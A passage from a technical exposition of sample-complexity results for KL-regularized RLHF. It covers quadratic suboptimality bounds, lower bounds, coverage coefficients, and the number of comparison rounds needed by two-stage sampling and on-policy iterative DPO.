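| 0.025 | 56.2% | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 0.025 |

Halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the loss by 3.7, and halving it again divides the loss by 3.9. For very small errors the factor is 4. The bound from absolute errors only halves each time.

This reduces the number of comparisons the developer needs. Estimating the lead to within 0.094 is enough to keep the loss to 0.01, whereas a guarantee based on absolute errors would require estimating it to within 0.01. A standard error of 0.094 takes only about 450 comparisons, while one of 0.01 takes 40,000, as in the choice between main policies.

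For errors above τ, doubling the error no longer quadruples the loss. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 only triples the loss, and the loss never exceeds τ·log 2, or 0.069, however large the error becomes.

### Counting the possible reward functions

With more than two responses, the number of labels needed also depends on how many reward functions the developer has to tell apart. This is measured by the covering number N(ε), the smallest number of functions such that every reward function in the class lies within ε of one of them for every prompt and response.

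Suppose the class had exactly N candidates. The probability that a wrong candidate fits n labels better than the true one falls exponentially in n times its mean squared error. To rule out all N at once, the developer needs this product to be about log N. The mean squared error of the best-fitting candidate is therefore of order (log N)/n. For comparisons, Zhao and colleagues multiply it by e^B, because flat preferences carry less information. Combined with the quadratic bound, this gives a requirement of order

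n = e^B·log N/(τε),

provided that the labelled responses come from a suitable policy.

For linear rewards with d features and weights of length at most B, N(ε) is of order (1 + B/ε)^d, because each of the d weights can take roughly B/ε distinguishable values. The logarithm is about d·log(1/ε) for B = 1. In the running example it is 10·log 101, or about 46, and the formula then gives about 125,000 comparisons. The theorem of Xiong and colleagues gives 93 million with 36 rounds, but that figure includes comparisons for exploration, which the formula assumes is unnecessary.

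### No algorithm can do much better

Zhao and colleagues also prove lower bounds, one for numerical ratings and one for comparisons. For any τ below 1/4, any ε below 1/256 and any algorithm, there is a problem that requires at least order

min( log N/(τε), log N/ε² )

labels.

The hard problem has M equally likely prompts with two possible responses each, and π0 gives both responses equally often. At every prompt, one response is better by a small amount c, and knowing which is better at one prompt doesn't help identify the better response at any other. Each prompt receives about n/M labels, but detecting a difference of c takes about 1/c² labels. With fewer than that, the developer must guess at many prompts.

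A policy that gives both responses equally often loses about c²/(8τ) per prompt if c is small compared with τ, and about c/2 if c is large. Setting the loss equal to ε gives a lead c of order √(τε) in the first case and ε in the second. The number of labels, M/c², is therefore of order M/(τε) in the first case and M/ε² in the second.

Either response can be the better one at each prompt, so there are 2^M reward functions and log N is of order M. The printed proof has N = M instead, which would make log N far smaller, but its calculation supports the theorem when log N is of order M.

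These bounds apply to the number of labels, not the number of batches. In the theorem for ratings, each "round" is a single label. In the hard problem, π0 gives each of the two responses half the time, so half of its pairs contain two different responses. Sampling from later policies therefore can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two compared with one large batch from π0. Proving a lower bound on the number of rounds would require a problem in which π0 misses important responses.

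The lower bound also doesn't include the reward bound B, because its hard problem uses reward differences below 1/4, where the sigmoid is steep and each label is about as informative as a comparison can be. The lower bound therefore doesn't show whether the factor e^B in the upper bound is necessary.

### When regularization helps

The two terms in the lower bound are equal when ε = τ. When ε is smaller than τ, the first term is smaller, and regularization reduces the number of labels by a factor of τ/ε. For larger ε, the older rate still applies. This threshold is approximate because of constants, and the proof switches between its two cases at ε = τ/64.

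Suboptimality equals τ·KL(π̂‖π*), so ε < τ means the divergence from the optimal policy is below 1. The penalty starts to reduce the number of comparisons needed once the trained policy is fairly close to π*.

In the running example, ε is 0.01 and τ is 0.1. Ignoring constants, the two terms are 46,000 and 460,000 labels, so regularization reduces the requirement tenfold. These numbers only illustrate the scaling, because an ε of 0.01 is slightly above the range for which Zhao and colleagues prove the bound. If τ falls to 0.01, both terms are 460,000 and the reduction disappears. Lowering τ further doesn't raise the requirement, because the second term doesn't depend on τ.

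The saving also depends on what the developer wants to maximize. J includes the KL penalty, so a policy that maximizes J may not earn the highest possible reward. If π0 gives the best response with probability p, the shortfall can be as large as τ·log(1/p). To keep it below ε, the developer must set τ to at most ε/log(1/p), which makes 1/(τε) at least log(1/p)/ε². A developer who cares only about reward and uses the penalty to learn faster therefore gets the older 1/ε² rate.

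Two papers find the same crossover in other settings. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies a single batch of ratings from π0 and gives upper and lower bounds on suboptimality that match up to logarithmic factors on both sides of the crossover. Near the crossover, both bounds are of order τ. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that updates after every observation. The learner's regret over n observations grows roughly as log²n/τ when regularization is strong, and as √n, independently of τ, when it is weak.

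### The error has to be small under an unknown policy

The quadratic bound averages the squared error over responses from π_s, a policy between π* and π̂. Because π_s depends on the true reward, the developer can't sample from it. A small error under π0 may not be enough to make the bound small.

In the earlier example, π0 gives the correct answer to a prompt with probability 0.000045 and otherwise refuses. If the developer estimates the correct answer's reward as 0.5 instead of 1, the mean squared error under π0 is only 0.000011, because π0 almost never gives that answer. Dividing this error by τ gives an estimated loss of about 0.0001. The actual loss is 0.065, almost 600 times as large, because π* gives the correct answer half the time and the trained policy gives it less than 1% of the time.

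The in-between policy can be removed from the bound if the developer underestimates rewards on purpose. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, subtract an uncertainty penalty from the fitted reward that is large enough to keep the result below r* everywhere, with high probability. The error Δ is then never positive. Moving from π* towards π̂ takes probability away from the responses with the most underestimated rewards, which are also the ones with the largest squared errors. The mean squared error is therefore largest at π*, and

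J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/τ)·E_π*[Δ²].

The developer now needs data that cover only the optimal policy. Xiong and colleagues subtract a similar penalty in their offline method, but their linear bound keeps the rate at 1/ε². With the quadratic bound, the number of ratings is of order D²·log N/(τε). For linear rewards,

D² = E_π*[φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ],

where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over responses from π0. The coefficient D² is large when π* often gives responses whose features are rare under π0. The same paper extends the method to comparisons, with a coefficient adapted to pairs.

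A coverage factor multiplies the number of comparisons needed, and this is partly unavoidable. Let C* be the largest ratio π*(a|x)/π0(a|x). For data from π0 alone, Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove a lower bound of order C*·log N·min(1/(τε), 1/ε²). In the refusal example, C* is about 11,000. But C* and D² can differ widely, and D² may be much smaller when rare responses share features with common ones.

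Simulations in that paper agree with the predicted rate. On a two-response problem, suboptimality averaged over 100 trials fell roughly as 1/n. Poorer coverage by π0 raised the suboptimality at a given n but did not change the rate.

### Sharper counts and other penalties

The offline bound can be loose in its dependence on dimension. For linear rewards, D² equals d even when π0 equals π*, because the average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is then the trace of the d×d identity matrix. Log N is also of order d, so the bound becomes d²/(τε), a factor of d above the lower bound.

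Ji, Di and colleagues remove a similar excess in a simpler setting with S prompts, A responses to each, and an unrelated reward for every prompt-response pair. The method of Zhao, Ji and colleagues needs up to S²A²C*/(τε) ratings in this setting. Ji, Di and colleagues reduce this to SAC*/(τε) by basing each response's uncertainty penalty only on the number of ratings for that response. A penalty that has to hold for the whole class of reward functions at once is larger than necessary.

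They also raise the lower bound by a factor of A, so it matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. The earlier lower bound used only two responses per prompt, so it couldn't show how the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of responses. The new bound settles the rate when the rewards of different responses are unrelated, but a language model has far too many possible responses for a bound proportional to A to be useful. The extra factor of d for linear rewards may also be avoidable, though their proof doesn't cover that case.

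Some results instead use the forward KL divergence, KL(π0‖π), as the penalty, which discourages the new policy from abandoning responses that π0 gives. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove a requirement of order C*·D²·log N/(τε), again assuming coverage of only the optimal policy. Earlier work on this penalty had only reached 1/ε². The factor C* doesn't appear in their lower bound, so it may be an artifact of the proof. As with the usual penalty, the 1/ε² rate returns when regularization is weak.

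Penalties that grow faster than KL for rare responses can remove the bound's dependence on coverage. One example is the χ² divergence, defined as half the average of (π(a|x)/π0(a|x) − 1)² under π0. Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that with this penalty, about log N/(τε) ratings are enough regardless of which responses π0 covers, without deliberate underestimation.

This saving has a drawback, because the optimal policy also changes. With rewards between 0 and 1, the χ² penalty lets the optimal policy raise a response's probability by a factor of at most 1 + 1/τ, or 11 for τ = 0.1. The usual KL penalty allows a factor of up to e^10 for the same τ. In the refusal example, the best policy under the χ² penalty gives the correct answer about once in 2,000 attempts. This policy takes little data to learn because it is close to π0.

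The table compares the main results for linear rewards, with the exception of the row for unrelated rewards. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Analysis | Labels needed | Effect of B | Coverage by π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, batch algorithm | d²/ε² | square of the curvature factor, about e^(2B) | not needed, because an exploring policy supplies it |
| Zhao and colleagues, upper bound for small ε | d/(τε) | e^B | all responses |
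| Zhao and colleagues, lower bound | smaller of d/(τε) and d/ε² | none | good in the hard problem |
| Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), usual KL penalty | D²·d/(τε) | fixed at B = 1 | responses of π* |
| Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), χ² penalty | d/(τε) | fixed at B = 1 | not needed |
| Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), forward KL penalty | C*·D²·d/(τε) | fixed at B = 1 | responses of π* |
| Ji, Di and colleagues, unrelated rewards | SAC*/(τε) if ε < τ, otherwise SAC*/ε² | fixed at B = 1 | responses of π* |
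| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | e^(1/τ)·d/(τε) | fixed at B = 1 | not assumed, but the factor e^(1/τ) covers the worst case |

The last row, which follows Ji, Di and colleagues, shows how many comparisons a guarantee requires when the developer neither assumes coverage nor deliberately underestimates rewards.

### Why the sampling policy should change

With the usual KL penalty, a new round can lower C* by changing the policy that generates the data. In the refusal example, suppose training on a first batch raises the model's rate of correct answers to 5%. The ratio for the next batch then falls from about 11,000 to 10, and about one pair in ten contains both responses.

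*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a learner can also remove the dependence on coverage entirely by updating after every label. A developer who works in batches instead needs the first batch to bring the sampling policy close enough to π* for the quadratic bound to apply. Zhao and colleagues show that one such change of policy is enough when π0 covers the possible responses.

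## Two rounds when the starting model covers the possible responses

Zhao and colleagues call their algorithm two-stage mixed-policy sampling. The developer collects one batch of comparisons from the reference policy π0 and a second, final batch from the policy trained on the first. The number of features, the KL coefficient and the target accuracy affect the size of the batches but not the number of rounds. But π0 has to cover every possible response, which is a much stronger requirement than that of the batch algorithms of Xiong and colleagues.

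### The algorithm

1. The developer draws n₁ prompts, samples both responses to each from π0, and has annotators label the pairs.
2. The developer fits a reward function r̂₁ to these labels by maximum likelihood and computes π̂₁, the optimal policy for r̂₁.
3. The developer draws n₂ new prompts, samples both responses to each from π̂₁, and has annotators label these pairs too.
4. The developer fits r̂₂ to the comparisons from both rounds together and releases π̂₂, the optimal policy for r̂₂.

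The developer doesn't have to estimate uncertainty or search for an exploring policy. The guarantee applies to the last policy, so the developer also doesn't need a validation set to choose among several policies.

The proof requires fitted rewards between 0 and B. A developer with a separate reward model can clip its scores to this range, but Zhao and colleagues note that DPO has no comparable limit. This matters when coverage is incomplete. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that a policy trained with DPO can then end up infinitely far from π0 in KL divergence, even though the DPO loss comes from an objective that penalizes this divergence.

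### Measuring coverage for comparisons

Let g(x,a) be the difference between two candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient D² is the smallest number such that, for every such g, some shift b(x) satisfies

(g(x,a) − b(x))² ≤ D²·E[Var_π0(g(x,a′))]

for every prompt x and every response a that π0 can give. On the right is the variance of g over π0's responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts. A small D² therefore rules out large disagreements on unusual responses. The shift is there because comparisons reveal only reward differences. Read literally, the printed definition lets b depend on the response, which would make the left side zero. The proof uses one shift for all responses to a prompt.

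For linear rewards, let φ̄(x) be the average feature vector of π0's responses to x, and let Σ be the average of (φ − φ̄)(φ − φ̄)ᵀ under π0. With the average of g as the shift, the coefficient becomes

D² = max (φ(x,a) − φ̄(x))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x,a) − φ̄(x)),

where the maximum is over all prompts and responses. The average of the same expression under π0 is the trace of the d×d identity matrix, which is d. A maximum can't be smaller than an average, so D² is at least d. A better choice of shift can lower it by a factor of four at most, so D² is always at least of order d. Zhao and colleagues note that a specially designed sampling policy can reach that order.

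The running example uses D² = 10, the lowest value for ten features with this choice of shift. Coverage can easily be worse in practice. If one feature marks a trait that appears in one response in 1,000, independently of the other features, its variance under π0 is about 0.001, so a response with the trait raises D² to about 1,000.

### The batch sizes

The theorem for comparisons sets

n₁ = (D²/τ²)·e^B·log N,

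n₂ = (1/(τε))·e^B·log N,

up to constants, where N is the covering number of the reward class. With high probability, π̂₂ then has suboptimality of order ε. A matching theorem for numerical ratings has B² in place of e^B.

In the running example, each round needs 1,000 comparisons before multiplying by e^B (about 2.7) and log N (about 46). With those factors, the two rounds need about 250,000 comparisons in total. That is far below the 93 million from Xiong and colleagues' theorem, but their theorem doesn't require any assumption about what π0 covers.

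### Why one change of policy is enough

Let Δ be the error of a fitted reward after subtracting a suitable shift for each prompt. When r̂₁ is fitted to n₁ comparisons from π0, the mean of Δ² under π0 is of order e^B·log N/n₁. On any single response, Δ² is at most D² times this mean, by the definition of D². The theorem chooses n₁ so that this bound is at most τ², and therefore |Δ| is at most τ for every response that π0 can give. The same holds for r̂₂, because the final fit includes the data from round one.

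An error of τ changes the exponent in the optimal policy by only 1. The quadratic suboptimality bound involves a policy π_s whose reward lies between r* and r̂₂. That reward is within τ of r*, which is itself within τ of r̂₁, so the exponents of π_s and π̂₁ differ by at most 2. The ratio of their unnormalized probabilities is then at most e². Normalization can add another factor of e², which gives

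π_s(a|x)/π̂₁(a|x) ≤ e⁴ ≈ 55

for every prompt and response. The developer can't sample from π_s, but π̂₁ gives each response at least 1/55 as often.

The rest of the argument uses the comparisons from round two:

J(π*) − J(π̂₂) ≤ (1/τ)·E_{π_s}[Δ²]

≤ (e⁴/τ)·E_{π̂₁}[Δ²]

≲ (e⁴/τ)·e^B·log N/n₂.

The last line doesn't contain D². In round two, the developer measures the reward error on responses from π̂₁, which are roughly the responses that matter for π*, so poor coverage hurts the developer only in round one.

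In the running example, round one determines every reward to within 0.1, apart from the shifts. The variance form of the quadratic bound then implies that π̂₁ is at most τ/2, or 0.05, below the optimum. Round two has to reduce this gap to 0.01.

### How much the second round saves

Suppose the developer instead collects all n comparisons from π0 and releases π̂₁. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) list a bound for this case with ratings. A version for comparisons, derived here from the quadratic bound and the definition of D², is

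J(π*) − J(π̂₁) ≤ (1/τ)·E_{π_s}[Δ²] ≲ (D²/τ)·e^B·log N/n.

Ignoring the common factors, one round therefore needs D²/(τε) comparisons, and two rounds need D²/τ² + 1/(τε). The table compares these totals for D² = 10 and τ = 0.1.

| Target ε | One round | Two rounds | One round divided by two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5.0 |
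| 0.001 | 100,000 | 11,000 | 9.1 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 101,000 | 9.9 |

The ratio in the last column is

D²/(1 + D²·ε/τ).

When ε is at least τ, the ratio is below 1 and one round is as good as two, because the first batch brings the suboptimality down to about τ. As ε falls, the ratio approaches D². It reaches half of D² at ε = τ/D², the value in the running example.

The ratio also can't exceed τ/ε, however large D² is. In the earlier refusal example, π0 gives the correct answer about once in 22,000 attempts, so D² is about 22,000. Leaving out the common factors, one round needs about 22 million comparisons and two rounds need 2.2 million. Nearly all of those 2.2 million are in round one, because π0 so rarely produces the correct answer.

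A developer who cares only about reward, and so has to set τ below ε, gains nothing from the second round in these bounds.

The table leaves out the factor e⁴, which multiplies the second batch but doesn't appear in the one-round bound. Including it raises the two-round total for ε = 0.01 from 2,000 to about 56,000, compared with 10,000 for one round. A first batch four times as large limits the reward error to at most τ/2, which reduces the factor to e² and the total to about 11,400. The proof therefore guarantees no saving in the running example. It does guarantee one at ε = 0.001, where two rounds need about 43,000 comparisons if the first batch is 16 times as large, and one round needs 100,000. The factor e⁴, about 55, assumes the worst possible combination of errors in the two reward fits, so the actual saving may be larger.

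Lower bounds show that the advantage of a second round is partly real. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove a one-round lower bound for ratings in which a coverage ratio multiplies 1/(τε). With two rounds, the coverage term doesn't grow as ε shrinks, so two rounds need fewer ratings in their hard problems once ε is small enough. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons. If every pair comes from π0, then on some problems KL(π*‖π̂) eventually falls no faster than a coverage coefficient divided by n. In their hard problem, π0 rarely gives some of the responses that π* gives often.

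Zhao and colleagues also tested the algorithm on synthetic comparisons. Each prompt was a random ten-dimensional vector with five possible responses, and π0 chose each response with equal probability. Two equal batches gave much lower suboptimality than a single batch of the same total size. This is an easy setting for coverage, since no policy can give a response more than five times as often as π0 does. The test supports changing the policy once, but doesn't show how the saving depends on D².

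### Coverage of policies near π0

Zhao and colleagues give a second guarantee under a condition from Song and colleagues called local KL-ball coverage. Its coefficient C_ρ is the largest ratio π(a|x)/π0(a|x) reached by any policy whose average KL divergence from π0 is at most ρ. Song and colleagues used this condition to analyse methods that fit a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons and then train the policy on its own samples. They call such methods online, but annotators label nothing new during training, so the whole process is a single round.

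With ρ = 2B/τ, both batches in the second guarantee have size

C_ρ·e^B·log N/(τε).

The coverage term again multiplies the rate. The second round no longer improves the guarantee, because the proof bounds the suboptimality of π̂₁ using only comparisons from π0, so the developer could stop after round one. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a second round can make the coverage term additive under this condition.

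Either coefficient can be much larger than the other. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely prompts with two equally likely responses each, and the rewards at one prompt give no information about those at another. No policy can more than double a response's probability, so C_ρ is at most 2, but D² is 1,000. Leaving out the factors common to both bounds, the local bound requires at most 2,000 comparisons for one round, while the two-round theorem requires 101,000. C_ρ can instead be far larger than D² when responses share features. A response that π0 almost never gives can make C_ρ enormous, while D² stays near d if that response's features are common in other responses.

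Local coverage can be demanding even though it concerns only policies fairly close to π0. Song and colleagues point out that a limit on KL divergence doesn't stop a policy from greatly increasing the probability of a rare response. In the running example, ρ is 20. If π0 gives some response with probability e^(−200), a policy can give it a tenth of the time and still have a divergence just under 20. The ratio of the policy's probability to π0's is then e^200/10. Probabilities this small are normal for long pieces of text, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

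The proof requires a much weaker condition than the full one. Every policy used in the proof is optimal for some reward between 0 and B, so the general limit e^(B/τ) can replace C_ρ. This gives a one-round guarantee without any coverage assumption, but it requires about 22 million comparisons in the running example, not counting the common factors.

### What the assumption replaces

Hybrid methods, such as the second algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, start from an existing dataset and then collect new comparisons over many rounds. Zhao and colleagues say that these methods need on the order of A rounds when each prompt has A possible responses, while their own method needs two. They add that hybrid bounds depend on both the coverage of the data and the complexity of the reward class, whereas their own round count depends on neither.

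However, Xiong and colleagues need offline data to cover only one direction in feature space, whereas a moderate D² requires π0 to cover every direction in which any response can differ from the average. A hybrid method uses its many rounds to find information that the two-round theorem assumes π0 already provides.

Zhao and colleagues support their assumption with two observations. Picking the best of several responses from π0 performs competitively with carefully tuned reinforcement learning on open-ended conversation, and π0 can solve most math problems given several attempts. These observations suggest that good responses aren't rare under π0. They provide little evidence about D², which depends on the least typical response π0 can give, good or bad. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some positive probability, so the maximum that determines D² is taken over gibberish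 too.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by some of the same authors, describes the coverage assumption as relatively strong and incompatible with practical RLHF. Ji, Di and colleagues call uniform coverage more stringent than what their one-round method needs, which is coverage of π* alone.

The factor e^B also remains in both rounds. Raising B from 1 to 5 makes each batch about 55 times larger, not counting any change in log N. In round one, the factor arises partly because the proof requires every reward to be estimated to within τ, even for very poor responses, which is stricter than necessary. Annotators reject these responses so consistently that the labels give little information about their exact rewards, but the optimal policy hardly depends on those exact values.

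Bad responses still need some coverage, because a plain maximum-likelihood fit can overrate them. Suppose every answer to a prompt has a true reward of 0, and π0 gives one nonsensical answer with probability 0.0001. If no pair in round one contains that answer and nothing else in the data indicates its reward, the fit may assign it 1 instead of 0. With τ = 0.1, the intermediate policy π̂₁ then gives the nonsensical answer 69% of the time and falls 0.57 short of the optimum on that prompt. Annotators would see the answer in round two and reject it, which would correct the estimate. But the new fit could overrate another answer that nobody has seen yet, and the algorithm has no third round to correct that.

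## Logarithmically many rounds when each batch comes from the latest model

The two-round scheme of Zhao and colleagues needs a first batch large enough to determine every reward to within τ. A developer who can run more rounds can start with a smaller batch, because each update makes the next batch more informative. Kim and colleagues prove that the error in the policy parameter then shrinks by a constant factor in every round, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. Four rounds are enough in the running example. Each batch must still exceed a threshold that depends on how well π0 covers the optimal policy, and this threshold can be very large.

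### The algorithm

Kim and colleagues analyse a basic form of iterative DPO with no exploration mechanism. It starts with π̂₀ = π0. In each round, the developer draws all m pairs from the latest policy π̂_t and fits π̂_{t+1} to those comparisons alone, using the DPO loss with π0 as the reference policy.

As in the two-round scheme, the guarantee applies to the last policy. In the linear setting, each fit is a convex problem, which standard methods solve efficiently.

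Discarding the earlier batches simplifies the proof because each round can be analyzed separately. If the batches are the same size, pooling them would give at most T times as much data as the newest batch alone, so the waste is limited when T is small.

The reference policy has to stay at π0. If the developer used the latest policy as the reference, every round would multiply in another factor of exp(r*/τ). After T perfect updates, the policy would be proportional to π0·exp(T·r*/τ), which is the optimal policy for a KL coefficient of τ/T. Four rounds would reduce the effective coefficient from 0.1 to 0.025, and further rounds would push the policy towards giving only the highest-reward response.

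### Coverage near the optimal policy

Let w be the policy parameter, which is the reward weight vector divided by τ. The policies under consideration have the form

π_w(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x)·exp(⟨w, φ(x,a)⟩),

and the optimal policy has parameter w*. The length of w* is at most R = B/τ, or 10 in the running example. Since π0 has parameter 0, the error before any training is at most R.

Kim and colleagues measure how informative a policy's responses are by their feature covariance,

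V(π) = E[(φ(x,a) − φ̄(x))(φ(x,a) − φ̄(x))ᵀ],

where φ̄(x) is the average feature vector of π's responses to x. If two responses to the same prompt come independently from π, their squared feature difference along a direction z averages 2·zᵀV(π)z. A small value means that annotators rarely see a pair that differs along z.

The coverage of π* by π is the smallest number C for which zᵀV(π*)z ≤ C·zᵀV(π)z in every direction z. The local coverage coefficient C(r) is the largest value of this coverage over all policies π whose parameter lies within distance r of w*. It equals 1 at r = 0, where the only such policy is π* itself, and it never decreases as r grows.

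The refusal example shows how quickly C(r) can change. If the correct answer has feature 1, the refusal has feature 0, the reward difference is 1, and τ = 0.1, then w* is 10. A policy whose parameter is r too low has the coefficient (2 + e^r + e^(−r))/4, which is also C(r).

| Parameter error r | Rate of correct answers | Pairs with both responses | C(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.009% | 5,500 |
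| 3.7 | 2.4% | 4.7% | 10.6 |
| 2 | 12% | 21% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 27% | 39% | 1.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Reducing the error from 10 to 3.7 makes the next batch over 500 times as informative, although the model still refuses almost every time. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. A large enough batch moves the policy into a region around π* where every policy has better coverage, so the next batch reduces the error further.

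The proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model and three other conditions. The optimal policy must belong to the linear class above. The covariance V(π*) must be at least some λ > 0 in every direction, so that responses from π* give information about every weight. The square root of C(r) must be a convex function of r, though a slightly weaker growth condition also works. If C(r) meets neither of these last two conditions, the developer can replace it with the general upper bound e^(2r), whose square root is convex.

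### How one batch reduces the error

Suppose the latest parameter is within r_t of w*, and let ŵ be the parameter fitted to the next batch. The proof bounds the error of ŵ in four steps.

Maximum likelihood on m comparisons estimates preference probabilities with mean squared error of order d/m, up to logarithmic factors, for pairs sampled from π̂_t. Dividing by the smallest slope of the sigmoid converts this into a bound on the error in reward differences, which is larger by a factor of e^(4B).

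The third step relates reward differences to the covariance. The reward error at a response is τ⟨ŵ − w*, φ(x,a)⟩, apart from a shift that is the same for all responses to a prompt. For two independent responses, the mean squared error in the reward difference is therefore

2τ²·(ŵ − w*)ᵀ V(π̂_t) (ŵ − w*).

The fourth step uses coverage and the lower bound λ to turn this quantity into a distance:

‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ (1/λ)·(ŵ − w*)ᵀ V(π*) (ŵ − w*)

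≤ (C(r_t)/λ)·(ŵ − w*)ᵀ V(π̂_t) (ŵ − w*).

Together the steps give the recursion

r_{t+1}² = ξ·C(r_t), where ξ = 52·e^(4B)·d·log(9Bm/δ)/(λτ²m).

It holds with probability at least 1 − δ if r_{t+1} is at most R and at most 1/(2τ). The squared error after the next round is thus proportional to C(r_t)/m, up to a logarithmic factor.

The number of features d affects the batch size through ξ. The theorem of Xiong and colleagues requires a number of rounds proportional to d because, in their worst case, each batch gives information about only one direction. Here V(π̂_t) is at least λ/C(r_t) in every direction, so even the first batch gives some information about every weight.

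### Why the error keeps shrinking

If a batch is large enough that ξ·C(R) ≤ η²R² for some contraction factor η below 1, the first update reduces the error from R to at most ηR. The same batch size works for later rounds because of the convexity assumption, which makes the new error √(ξC(r)) a convex function of the old error r. This curve is at or below the line ηr at r = R, and it stays at or below the line as r decreases, until r reaches a lower limit of at most e√ξ/η. Above this limit, every round multiplies the error by η or less.

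The main theorem of Kim and colleagues follows. When m exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R), then with high probability

KL(π̂_T‖π*) ≤ ‖ŵ_T − w*‖² ≤ max(e²ξ/η², R²η^(2T)).

The first term depends on the batch size and the second on the number of rounds. Covering all T rounds at once adds only a factor of T inside the logarithm in ξ.

Multiplying by τ gives a bound on suboptimality, so a developer who wants J(π*) − J(π̂_T) ≤ ε needs a parameter error of at most

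q = √(ε/τ).

Since R = B/τ, the ratio R/q equals B/√(τε), and the number of rounds is

T = log(B/√(τε))/log(1/η), rounded up.

In the running example, q is about 0.32. At η = 1/e, an error of 10 falls to 0.50 after three rounds and to 0.18 after four. The table compares this round count with the corrected count for Xiong and colleagues' exploring algorithm.

| Target ε | Parameter error q | Rounds of on-policy DPO, η = 1/e | Rounds with the exploring policy |
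|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 4 | 110 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 5 | 159 |
| 0.0001 | 0.032 | 6 | 208 |

The number of rounds grows with log(1/ε) for both algorithms, but on-policy DPO avoids the factor d. At ε = 0.01, on-policy DPO needs four rounds when B = 1 and six when B = 5. However, it needs larger batches when π0 covers π* poorly, while the exploring algorithm doesn't assume that π0 covers π*.

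The error can also fall much faster than the theorem guarantees. The next table iterates the recursion for two coverage curves that both start at C(10) = e^20. On the first curve, coverage improves as slowly as the convexity assumption allows. The second curve is the general bound e^(2r). Both use the same batch size, chosen so that the first round multiplies the error by 1/e.

| Round | Error with the slowest improvement | Error with C(r) = e^(2r) |
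|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

With the steep curve, two rounds are enough, because a batch large enough to make progress under very poor coverage is far larger than necessary once coverage has improved.

The refusal example is similar. A first batch of 400,000 pairs from π0 contains about 36 pairs with both responses, which determine the reward difference to within about 0.37, or 3.7 in parameter units. If the estimate is too low by that much, the new policy gives the correct answer 2.4% of the time. A second batch of the same size then contains nearly 19,000 such pairs and reduces the parameter error to about 0.16, half of what the target allows. Reaching the target in one round would take 56 million pairs. These figures assume typical errors, so an unlucky first batch could require a third round.

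### How large the batches must be

Leaving out constants and logarithms, and treating η as a constant, the theorem asks for

m = e^(4B)·(d/λ)·max(1/(τε), C(R)/B²)

comparisons in each round. The first term in the maximum covers the final accuracy and has the same 1/(τε) rate as the theorem of Zhao and colleagues. The second is the coverage threshold, which doesn't depend on ε.

For the running example, e^(4B) is about 55. Features have length at most 1, so the d eigenvalues of V(π*) add up to at most 1 and λ can't exceed 1/d. In the best case, d/λ is therefore 100, and the number of comparisons needed per round is 5,500 times the larger of 1,000 and C(10). If C(10) is below 1,000, that is 5.5 million per round and 22 million in total. The total stays below the exploring algorithm's 285 million as long as C(10) is less than about 13,000.

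These numbers show only how the requirement scales. With the proof's constants and logarithmic factors included, each batch would need about 500 billion comparisons even under good coverage.

A small λ can raise the requirement much further. Suppose π0 gives two responses equally often and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. With τ = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the better one 99.995% of the time, so λ is at most 0.000045 and the factor 1/λ is at least 22,000. On-policy batches also become less informative about w, since nearly every pair from a well-trained policy contains two copies of the better response. Errors in the estimated reward difference hardly change π* or its value, but they still add to the distance between parameters, which is what the theorem bounds.

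Kim and colleagues call the curvature factor mild compared with coverage, and in most of their comparisons they assume bounded rewards, which makes the factor a constant. That is reasonable for B = 1 but not for B = 5, where the factor is about nine million times larger and multiplies the coverage threshold.

### The cost of sampling only from the starting model

Kim and colleagues' lower bound for methods that draw all their pairs from π0 shows why later rounds help. The proof uses a hard problem with one prompt and d + 1 possible responses. For d = 10 and R = 10, π0 gives one response about 99.9% of the time and each of the ten others with probability 0.00012. The optimal policy gives all eleven almost equally often.

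The candidate reward functions differ slightly in how they rank the ten rare responses. A pair gives information about this ranking only if it contains at least one of them, which happens about once in 400 pairs. With too few such pairs, no method can identify the right candidate more than half the time. The resulting bound is

KL(π*‖π̂) ≥ order of min(C(R)/n, 1/d²).

Here C(R) measures parameter distance by the sum of absolute differences and is of order e^R. The proof makes clear that this bound is for that distance measure, although the printed theorem states it for others.

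The proof also sets τ to 1 when computing the label probabilities. A smaller τ means smaller reward differences for the same policies, so the developer learns less from each label. Repeating the calculation with a general τ replaces C(R)/n with C(R)/(τ²n). When the two policies are close, the two directions of the KL divergence are nearly equal, and the number of comparisons needed is of order C(R)/(τε). This has the same form as the one-round lower bound for ratings by Zhao, Ji and colleagues.

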